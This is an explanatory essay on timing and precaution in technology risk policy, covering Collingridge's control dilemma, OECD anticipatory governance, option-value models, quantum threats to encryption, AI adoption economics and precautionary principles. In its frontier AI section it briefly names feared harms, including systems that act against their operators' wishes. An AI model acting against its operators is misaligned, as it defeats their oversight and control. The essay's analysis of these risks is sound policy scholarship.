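# Governing technology risks before they arrive: timing, migration and precaution

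## What it means to govern a technology risk before it arrives

Governments sometimes have to decide how to respond to a technological danger that does not exist yet. Specialists can describe the danger, but they disagree about when it will arrive, how much harm it will do and whether it will arrive at all. Protection costs money now and can take years to install, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

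Internet encryption is a clear example. Most of it relies at some point on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of matter, could solve quickly. No one is publicly known to have built one large enough. Replacing the encryption means changing software and hardware in banks, hospitals, ministries and billions of phones, and engineers would have to finish before such a computer exists.

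A government can leave a technology risk alone until something goes wrong. Under this reactive policy, courts award damages, engineers repair what broke, and legislators write rules after the accident. Nobody pays for protection against harms that never occur, and the rules fit what actually happened. The policy fails when the harm cannot be undone. For example, no court can restore secrecy once a rival has read a secret. Precautionary policy responds to a threat before harm occurs. Under the precautionary principle, which has mild and strict versions, a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself excuse inaction against a serious danger. Anticipatory policy is broader than either and covers all the ways of studying, preparing for and steering a technology before anyone knows its effects. It may lead to a ban, a technical standard, a research grant or a decision to look again in two years.

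Since Frank Knight drew the distinction in 1921, economists have spoken of risk where people know the odds and of uncertainty where they do not. Everyday speech uses "risk" for both, as does the phrase "technology risk". An insurer covering ten thousand houses against fire deals in risk, because past fires give a fair estimate of next year's. No comparable record exists for a machine that nobody has built. Governments still ask experts to put a number on the chance, but the number expresses the experts' judgment, and an equally qualified panel might give another.

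A government can make two kinds of mistake when deciding whether to act on a technology risk. It can raise a false alarm, spending heavily against a danger that never comes and perhaps holding back a useful technology. Or it can act too late and suffer harm that earlier work would have prevented, often after paying extra for engineers to do in a hurry what they could have done slowly. Officials who demand stronger evidence before acting will raise fewer false alarms but act late more often. Waiting also has some value, called option value, because it keeps a choice open until people know more, so officials who act late may have had good reason to wait.

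Political incentives often favour acting too late over acting on a false alarm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared. People who stand to gain therefore organise early, while those who stand to lose may not know it yet. But some pressures work the other way, such as one in energy planning that the British scholar David Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners forecast generous growth in demand as a precaution and build power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast looks right even if demand would not have grown as much without the new stations.

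### The control dilemma

Collingridge is known for the dilemma he set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes slow because the technology is entrenched. Other technologies, businesses and habits have grown up around it, so changing it means changing them too. The car, whose history Collingridge studied, fits this pattern. By the time governments took exhaust fumes seriously, suburbs, refineries and many jobs depended on cars.

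Collingridge's main answer was for decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct, rather than to rely on better forecasting. He called a decision corrigible if people can soon discover that it was wrong and correct it cheaply. The cost of applying the remedy is what he called the control cost. Where nobody can know that cost beforehand, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little money. By this standard, many small power stations are better than a few giant ones, even if the giant ones produce cheaper electricity. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure are all signs that a decision will be hard to undo, and Collingridge traced them in tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He even said that society ought to avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps.

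Collingridge's advice to proceed in small steps is hard to follow when the danger may come all at once. Small steps work if errors show up early, while they are still small, but a sudden breach of the world's encryption would offer no such chance to learn. Protecting against such a breach may also require the kind of large, slow project that Collingridge distrusted. The entrenched technology in this case is the old encryption, while the quantum computer is still young. His advice about design holds up better. Cryptographers now speak of crypto-agility, the ability to swap one method for another without rebuilding the system, which is the same idea as corrigibility. Genus and Stirling note that, although Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they would gain any influence over the powerful.

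Collingridge's dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest statement implies, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews some forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks. A new technology can do harm through an old and well-understood mechanism. Its factories emit known pollutants, and "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators could also keep rare catastrophes in check where a few competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment and built in several layers of safety, as in civil aviation. Nuclear power is a more surprising example, since it was Collingridge's own leading case. The article puts the projected radiation deaths from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at zero.

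According to the same article, control has gone badly when the mechanism of harm is newly identified, when the harm depends heavily on how people and politicians respond, and when the capability is diffuse and weakly defined. By this test, encryption looks like one of the easier cases, since mathematicians can write down exactly how the attack would work, while advanced AI looks like one of the harder ones. In the optimistic record, rules usually lagged behind the harm and then caught up, but by the article's own account this counts as success only if the damage in between is neither sudden nor irreversible. When a catastrophe is foreseen, the dispute is over whether the damage would be sudden or irreversible.

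### Anticipatory governance

Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, found no significant use of the phrase "anticipatory governance" before 2001. It may owe something to "anticipatory democracy", Alvin Toffler's term in *Future Shock* for a style of public attention to technological change. The phrase took hold in the study of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. A 2003 US law required nanotechnology research to take account of social concerns and regular public input. The National Science Foundation then gave Arizona State University $6.2 million over five years for a centre to work on this.

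Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008) gave the idea its academic form in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*. They defined it as a shared capacity to imagine and criticise the questions that new technologies raise, and so to influence how they are resolved. Selin, one of the group, returned to this definition in *Negotiating Plausibility* (2014). Guston, another member, stressed that anticipation is different from prediction. The word's Latin roots mean taking something in beforehand, and the method is to discuss several plausible futures without assuming that any one of them will happen. Anticipatory governance also involves looking for measures between "doing" and "banning", such as licences, liability rules, testing regimes and codes of conduct.

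The Arizona centre combined foresight with public discussion and with social scientists working inside laboratories. One of its scenario workshops, held with a team developing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, led some of the researchers to change the focus of their work. The effect was modest, but it came when changing course was still easy. Guston's later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), defines the aim as managing new technologies "while such management is still possible". It also responds to critics who thought nanotechnology was too vague, and the public too ignorant of it, for the exercise to mean much.

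The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, turned the idea into general advice for governments. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements:

1. **Guiding values.** Governments should settle which values matter for a given technology, and build them into research agendas, design and regulation.
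2. **Strategic intelligence.** They should scan for weak signals of important new technologies, judge which ones are ripe for intervention, and assess possible futures.
3. **Stakeholder engagement.** They should bring in the public, researchers and companies early, and keep vocal vested interests from dominating.
4. **Agile regulation.** They should revise rules in cycles, test them in supervised trials, and use standards and other non-binding tools alongside law.
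5. **International cooperation.** They should develop shared evidence, principles and technical standards across borders.

These elements are capacities a government should have. How they are applied depends on the stage of the technology and the nature of the concern, and the framework does not specify how much to spend on a particular danger or in which year to start. In a companion summary, the OECD cites quantum computing as an example of a technology whose risks and benefits are "more speculative and removed from the present moment". That is a fair description of quantum computers but a poor guide to dealing with the encryption they threaten, because work on replacing that encryption has to start long before the computers arrive. The OECD (2025) has since applied the same five elements to AI.

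### Whether foresight changes decisions

Many people who study government foresight doubt that it makes much difference. Before 2020, many OECD countries had officially listed a pandemic as a highly probable risk but did very little to prepare for one, according to *The Triple Challenge of Embedding Strategic Foresight in Government*, a report from OPSI, the OECD's public-sector innovation unit.

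For *Understanding Foresight‐Policy Interactions*, Priebe, Veit and Warnke interviewed 31 German federal civil servants in 2021 and 2022. At the time, 35 officials worked mainly on foresight, and the ministries spent a total of over €10 million a year on it. The interviewees agreed that the main obstacle to foresight was the independence of each ministry. When a new problem spans several ministries, no ministry is responsible for it, and the foresight units had low rank and weak links to the people who draft laws. One official compared foresight to a "king without a kingdom". The interviewees did not favour a legal duty to use foresight either, since many expected such a duty to exist only on paper.

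Priebe and colleagues add that ministers use advice to improve decisions, but also to gain time or win support for something they have already decided. A foresight study can serve those last two purposes without changing anything.

The German study is better evidence of how insiders see the obstacles to foresight than of how often foresight fails, because it did not try to measure effects on policy and most of its interviewees had commissioned or run foresight work themselves. It also cites Singapore as a country whose public service adopted foresight successfully. *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013) reviewed evaluations of national programmes and found few formal evaluations and limited evidence of effects on policy. The evaluations did give some support to foresight as a way of setting priorities and building agreement. Nobody has shown that foresight is useless,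 but the pandemic example is a serious warning against treating a published forecast as a form of protection, because someone still needs the authority, the money and a deadline to act.

### Public-key encryption and quantum computers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the older, symmetric kind, sender and receiver use the same secret key, which they must first share safely. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, avoids the need to share a secret key in advance by using a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Browsers typically use public-key methods at the start of a connection to agree on a shared key, then switch to a faster symmetric cipher.

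Digital signatures also use a pair of keys. The owner applies the private key to a document, and anyone can check the result with the public key. A valid signature is evidence that the holder of the private key approved the document and that nobody has altered it since. Phones check signatures before installing updates, and browsers check them to make sure a bank's website is genuine.

The RSA system shows how the two keys fit together. The owner picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, say 3. To encrypt the number 4, a sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The owner raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, takes the remainder again and gets back 4. To sign the number 4, the owner raises it to the power 7 and takes the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature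 by raising 16 to the power 3 and confirming that the remainder is 4.

The 7 comes from the primes, because 3 × 7 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. So anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Real keys commonly use products of more than 600 digits, and no published method lets ordinary computers split a properly chosen number of that size in a practical time.

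In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His method turns the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 33, for example, one can divide successive powers of 5 by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then they repeat. The halfway term in this cycle of 10 is 23. Of the numbers on either side of it, 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and 24 shares the factor 3. (Some starting numbers fail, and one then tries another.) For a 600-digit number the cycle is far too long to step through. A quantum computer can put its basic units, called qubits, into a combination of many values at once and make those values interfere, so that measurements reveal the length of the cycle.

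A version of the same method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other widely used public-key family. Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable because the known quantum attack on them is weaker and longer keys can offset it. The danger is therefore to key exchange and digital signatures. An eavesdropper can already record encrypted traffic to read once a capable quantum computer exists, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The proposed remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on different mathematical problems that researchers believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently.

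### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term covers different systems as developers release better ones. These models are very large neural networks that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on enormous amounts of text, computer code and images. Developers find out much of what a model can do by testing it after training, because they do not program each ability separately. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

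The harms people fear from frontier AI include help with cyberattacks and weapons, and systems that act against their operators' wishes. Specialists still disagree about which of these harms are likely, how soon they might come and what would prevent them. By contrast, a government can tell from Shor's algorithm which codes will fail and what sort of machine will break them.

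## How to weigh acting now against waiting to learn more

In its simplest form, cost-benefit analysis recommends going ahead if the expected benefits of a decision exceed the expected costs. That treats the choice as now or never. A government can usually decide later, when it knows more, and since the 1970s economists have tried to work out what that option is worth.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that a developer wants to build on. If society leaves the land wild this year, it can still build next year, but once it builds, it cannot bring back the wilderness. So if people expect to learn more about what the wild land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, that a calculation that ignores future learning misses. Claude Henry published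 a similar result the same year and called it option value. Both results hold even for a society that cares only about average outcomes.

Suppose a new technology has a 0.8 probability of being safe. If it is safe, it yields 10 in each of the two periods it could be used. If it is harmful, it yields nothing, and deploying it in the first period causes a single loss, L. Everyone learns whether it is safe after the first period. Deploying now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2L, or 16 − 0.2L. A government that waits gives up the first period's gains and deploys in the second only if the technology proves safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. A permanent ban is worth nothing.

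| Loss if harmful (L) | Deploy now | Wait, then deploy if safe | Ban permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | −4 | 8 | 0 |

Deployment is better than a ban when L is below 80, and waiting is better than deployment when L is above 40. So for losses between 40 and 80, an official who compares only deployment with a ban will deploy, even though waiting is better than both.

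Waiting has value here only because people learn in the meantime. Suppose they never learned whether the technology was harmful, and a harmful technology did the same damage whenever a government first deployed it. With L at 60, deploying in the second period would yield 8 − 12 = −4 on average. A sensible government would not deploy, so waiting would be worth 0. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8, and that difference is the option value.

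Acting now can be the better choice even when the option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to a critic who had taken a positive option value to mean that waiting is better. With L at 20, learning raises the value of waiting from 4 to 8, so the option value is 4, but deploying now is worth 12. Arrow and Fisher had written that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action without ruling it out. Fisher and Hanemann also warned against estimating option value as a separate benefit and adding it on at the end. It comes from comparing the full set of choices, including those that remain open later.

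According to the OECD, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, all at once. If people already know the outcome, they have no reason to wait. If they can reverse the decision without loss, they may as well act now and change course if the results are bad. And if they will never know more than they do today, waiting only loses time.

### Damage and protection can both be irreversible

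In the example above, only the harm is irreversible, but protection also costs money that a government cannot get back. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observed that these two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". If a government orders power stations to install filters and then learns that the pollution was harmless, the money is already spent. That risk is a reason to wait. But if the pollution is ruining lakes, they may never recover from the damage done while the government waits, which is a reason to act now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both considerations, so it can recommend acting too early or too late.

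Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which acting now and waiting have nearly the same value. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years society will learn whether that figure will be $10 or $30 from then on, which are equally likely. The usual test favours acting at once, because the benefits of $2.5 billion exceed the cost. Yet waiting ten years, and acting only if the figure is $30, is better by $87 million.

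That advice to wait is fragile because it depends on how long the damage lasts and how much of the spending is lost for good, and officials may know neither very well. In the base case, natural processes remove 2 percent of the pollutant each year. If they remove only 1 percent, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if a government that changes its mind after ten years can recover 90 percent of what it spent.

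Pindyck finds that the advantage of waiting can grow even when the worst case gets worse. If the possible damage figures are $0 and $40 instead of $10 and $30, the average is the same, but the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million. With either set of figures, society will adopt the policy in year ten if the news is bad. Waiting gives it the chance to avoid spending $2 billion for nothing, and that gain is larger when the good news is better. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". It relies on the government being able to stop the pollution immediately in year ten. If the remedy took another fifteen years to install, the bad outcome would matter a great deal.

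Pindyck's continuous-time models give stronger support for delay. In the 2001 paper's main illustration, which uses rough figures for global warming, a policy is worth adopting only once its benefits exceed twice its cost. In the 1998 paper, more uncertainty always means more delay, though Pindyck concedes that it may be extreme to assume that none of the money spent on a policy can be recovered. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that irreversible spending often outweighs irreversible environmental damage, and re-examines whether this holds when damage becomes permanent past a tipping point.

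### Lead time can reverse the answer

A second example shows what happens when protection takes time. Suppose a threat is real with probability 0.2 and would cause damage of 100, while protection costs 15. Acting now costs 15 whether or not the threat is real. If the government waits for a warning and can install the protection afterwards, it pays only when the threat is real, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 15, or 3. If it cannot install the protection in time, it suffers the damage, and its expected cost is 0.2 × 100, or 20. The two cases differ only in lead time, which makes waiting much cheaper than acting now in the first and somewhat more expensive in the second. Encryption specialists make a similar comparison, measured in years, when they work out when to start a migration.

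Often nobody knows whether the protection would be ready in time. With these numbers, waiting is cheaper if the chance of finishing in time is above about 29 percent, so a government could reasonably wait even if it thought it would probably be late. But if the damage were 1,000 instead of 100, that chance would have to exceed 94 percent, so a government facing a very large loss needs to be almost sure it can finish in time if it waits.

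Preparing to respond faster can also lower the expected cost. Suppose that preparatory work costing 2, such as designing the protection and listing the systems that need it, would make it possible to install the protection after a warning. The government would then spend 2 now and an expected 3 later, for a total of 5, far below either 15 or 20. Crypto-agility is this kind of preparation, since it shortens a replacement that may not prove necessary. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for AI, arguing that building the capacity to govern it now is worthwhile for optimists and pessimists alike.

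### Whether the prospect of learning justifies more caution

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) proved that expecting to learn more about a danger justifies greater caution in the meantime only under particular conditions. They compared two societies facing the same danger, one that expects better evidence and one that expects to learn nothing further, and asked which should cut back more today.

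In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic over two periods. The damage comes in the second period and depends on the total consumed, less whatever has decayed. Before choosing how much to consume in the second period, people receive evidence about how toxic the product is. Arrow and Fisher's developer affects the future only by closing off a choice, but here early consumption also adds directly to later harm, as carbon dioxide emissions do.

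The prospect of better evidence has two opposing effects on early consumption. People who will know more can choose better later, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But their later choices will also depend on what they learn, which may be very good or very bad news, and this makes their future more variable as seen from today. People with what economists call prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is less certain, will want to cut back now.

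The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. If v is the function that turns consumption into well-being, risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues showed that better evidence justifies consuming less today if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, and more today if it is at most twice. They proved this for small risks, for risks with only two possible outcomes, and for a standard family of utility functions. Outside these cases, one can construct examples where better evidence justifies consuming less today and others where it justifies consuming more.

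For the utility functions economists use most, prudence exceeds twice risk aversion only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. This coefficient measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and add that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares. If the coefficient is above 1, as it is in many of these estimates, the prospect of learning is a reason to consume more of the suspect product now.

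They then added irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. This strengthens the case for caution. In one simulation with the coefficient at 0.5, the evidence could move the odds of high damage from even to 70–30 in either direction. The prospect of such evidence cut early consumption from 10 to 4 when people could remove the stock, and from 10 to less than 2 when they could not. With the coefficient at 2, the two effects worked in opposite directions, so early consumption could rise or fall.

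Gollier and colleagues' theorem is about how expecting to learn more changes how much a society should cut back now. It does not show that caution is unjustified when the coefficient is high, because both societies face the same danger and should both cut back sharply if it is bad enough. An official who says "we should wait for the science" and one who says "we should act because the science is unsettled" are each assuming which way the expectation of learning should change current policy, and neither can take that for granted.

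### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Most decisions about a new technology concern how fast to spread it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this decision in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, with generative AI in mind. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in the form of seriously harmful uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, and the damage grows with the power of the technology. Some of the sectors already using it then cannot switch back.

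Each year that passes without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If μ is the believed probability that a disaster is coming and λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

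A sector should switch to the new technology when the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss. That loss is the current yearly chance of disaster, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back, multiplied by the lasting harm of being stuck. Sectors with little to lose therefore switch first, and more dangerous ones follow as confidence grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

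Acemoglu and Lensman find that, if the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. A more powerful technology does more harm when misused, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them. In their illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. If the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

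These periods depend heavily on the chosen numbers. With future damage discounted at 4 percent a year, a permanent loss counts for 500 times its first-year size if the damage grows by 3.8 percent a year, but only about 71 times if it grows by 2.6 percent. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, and in the slower case it is only about 27 percent better after forty years, so society loses little by holding back. Someone who expects AI to transform production within a decade would expect to lose much more by waiting. Only the direction of the effects carries over to other settings.

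In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax on its use in each sector could correct this. If officials cannot set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting the less dangerous sectors choose freely and keeping the technology out of the others until the estimated risk has fallen.

In their model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), instead assumes that harms are discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Under that assumption, holding back adoption also delays learning about harms.

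Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 5. Suppose also that a gain next period is worth 0.9 of a gain today. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 20 percent. If use reveals the harm and the regulator can then withdraw the technology, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 32 percent. At 30 percent, the regulator accepts an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period in return for an expected gain of 0.63 in the next.

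The results of Gans's model change if nobody can withdraw the technology. With the same numbers, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 15 percent should start at about 73 percent of full scale, but would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn. One who puts it at 22 percent should start at about 44 percent, but would refuse the technology if there were nothing to learn. Optimistic regulators should therefore adopt more slowly when they can learn through use, while pessimistic ones can have reason to begin.

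The two papers differ mainly over whether information comes from the development itself or from separate research, a question Fisher and Hanemann had already raised in 1985. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field holds oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann added that even when only development yields the information, the decision depends heavily on how much development is needed. If a small trial reveals nearly everything, there is little reason to go further before seeing the result.

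For AI, whether to act now or wait probably depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials but can miss harms that depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a test and still change behaviour once millions use it. This is a good argument for learning through use where the damage is limited and people can correct it. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe, since the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach society something, and they list trials in a few sectors as a topic for further work.

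Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model, where limiting how fast a technology may scale up performs well. They note that some side effects become visible only after a technology has been used widely and for a long time. Both a short mass trial and a small trial lasting years would miss these effects.

Learning more about a technology's risks also does little to help a regulator if there is no alternative to switch to. Gans therefore favours public funding for several AI designs, even if one dominates the market. Nuclear power is a cautionary example, because military needs shaped the choice of reactor at the expense of designs that might have been safer or more efficient.

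### What governments would need to know

All these models start from probabilities, and small changes in them can reverse the advice. In the first example, with a loss of 60, raising the chance that the technology is safe from 0.8 to 0.9 makes immediate deployment worth 12 and waiting worth 9. Experts on advanced AI disagree by far more than that. Acemoglu and Lensman based their starting figure of 20 percent on a survey of AI experts about existential risk. They doubled the median answer of about 10 percent to cover lesser disasters too, and they acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values their model needs. Some economists respond by allowing for people's dislike of unknown odds as well as their dislike of risk. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list this among the effects that may support early action, though it can justify more caution without establishing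 how much.

The models also need a monetary value for catastrophe. Governments put a value on small changes in the risk of death when they design roads, but that method gives little guidance on valuing the end of a civilisation. The answer can depend almost entirely on the figure chosen. If L in the first example were 10,000, and a harmful technology did the same damage in either period, a government should deploy in the second period only if the remaining chance of harm were below about one in a thousand, which few tests could establish. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a dollar of output makes up for a dollar of damage, but acknowledge that this may not hold for existential risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026), a study of limits on AI development, does not put a value on catastrophe. It reports the risk of catastrophe alongside the value of the services customers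 lose, and leaves the trade-off to the reader.

Finally, waiting helps only if the learning happens, and happens soon enough to leave time to install the protection. In the first example the truth always comes out after one period. If it came out only some of the time, waiting would beat deployment at a loss of 60 only if the chance of learning were better than even. Pindyck saw little sign in 1998 that the uncertainty about the costs of global warming, acid rain or species extinction was being resolved. Years without a disaster can also mislead. They are reassuring in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because a disaster, if one is coming, is equally likely to arrive in any year. They are much less reassuring about a danger that begins only when a machine reaches a certain power. Decades without a quantum attack on encryption are weak evidence about the decade in which a large quantum computer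 exists, and years of safe use of weaker AI models are weak evidence about stronger ones.

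## The precautionary principle, its critics and the case for reacting

Economists' models of timing need probabilities, and for many new technologies nobody has reliable ones. The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to guide governments without them. West Germany built its environmental policy on an early form, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported that at least fourteen international documents contained a version of the principle. These versions differ so much that a government could comply with one while breaking another.

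### The main versions and their legal force

Lawyers and philosophers often quote Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify putting off cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can still decline to act because the damage would be minor or the remedy too expensive.

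The Rio Declaration is not a treaty, so it is not legally binding by itself, but its wording gained legal force where negotiators and legislators copied it. The 1992 climate convention contains a close version. Canada's environmental protection act uses the exact Rio definition, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca.

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a stricter version of the principle. Their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network publishes, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The activity's proponents bear the burden of proof, and decision-makers must examine every alternative,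 including doing nothing. The statement has no legal force. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) combines the two texts by repeating the Rio sentence without the word "cost-effective" and calling for proponents to prove "harmlessness".

The European Union's treaty made the principle a basis of environmental policy but did not define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gave guidance and extended the principle to human, animal and plant health. Under this guidance, officials should start with the most complete scientific evaluation they can get. Any measures should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with what the EU has done in similar situations. Officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as evidence improves.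 The Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations, but warns against aiming for zero risk.

EU courts have largely treated the principle as permission to act. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports during the mad cow disease epidemic. It held that EU institutions could protect health before the reality and seriousness of the risk became fully apparent. Where the institutions have broad discretion, judges intervene only if an institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded them. World trade rules are stricter, requiring a country that restricts food imports on incomplete evidence to look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

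The Commission described precaution as a general principle of international law. Sunstein found that opinion was still divided on whether it is one, and quoted a US official who compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn.

| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) | European Commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Harm that would breach the EU's chosen level of protection |
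| Evidence needed | Less than full scientific certainty | Cause and effect not fully established | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation |
| Response | Cost-effective measures, without delay | Precautionary measures, after a look at all alternatives | Proportionate measures open to review; possibly only research, or nothing |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | On the proponent | On the producer where law requires prior approval; otherwise case by case |
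| Legal force | None by itself; copied into treaties and statutes | None | Official guidance on a treaty principle that courts apply |

### Evidence, response and burden of proof

Disputes about "the" precautionary principle often fail to separate how much evidence is needed, what response should follow and who has the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a template by the economist Alan Randall that separates the first two. Under this template, if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, the government should use a remedy more potent than R. Someone can set E very low and still be moderate if R is mild.

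Scientists normally try hard to avoid announcing an effect that does not exist, even if that means missing some real ones. Many defenders of precaution want regulators to risk false alarms instead, because wrongly declaring a substance safe can be disastrous. Toxicologists routinely do this when they set a limit for people, usually by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100. The Commission also wants officials to consider a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. Such defaults can be wrong. When data are lacking, US regulators assume that a carcinogen has no safe dose, but Sunstein points to evidence that some toxic substances may be beneficial in very small amounts.

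Precautionary responses to uncertain risks range from a research grant to a ban. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, EU authorities may stop a product's distribution or withdraw it from the market when the data do not allow a complete evaluation of the risk. The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted versions of the principle mainly by the response they call for. In the mildest, uncertainty does not prevent regulation. A stricter version adds a safety margin, keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Another requires the best available technology. The strictest prohibits an activity unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk.

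The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already bear it in the EU, because they need approval before they can sell. The European Commission declined to extend that arrangement to every product. A law can require less than proof of absolute safety, as drug laws do, although critics sometimes object that such proof is impossible. The burden also affects how much anyone learns about harm, because companies have a reason to pay for tests if they need approval, and a reason not to look for harm if they can sell until somebody else proves it.

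### Whether a strong version forbids everything

Sunstein regards weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's, as sensible, even truisms. He objects to a strong version, under which governments must regulate any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule gives no guidance at all, because regulation also creates risks and the rule would therefore forbid the very regulation it requires.

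Some of these risks are lost benefits. Long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. Other risks come from whatever replaces the thing a government has restricted. In 2001 US officials were considering a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million and saved between 5 and 112 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water companies and that their customers would then dig private wells, where the water could contain even more arsenic.

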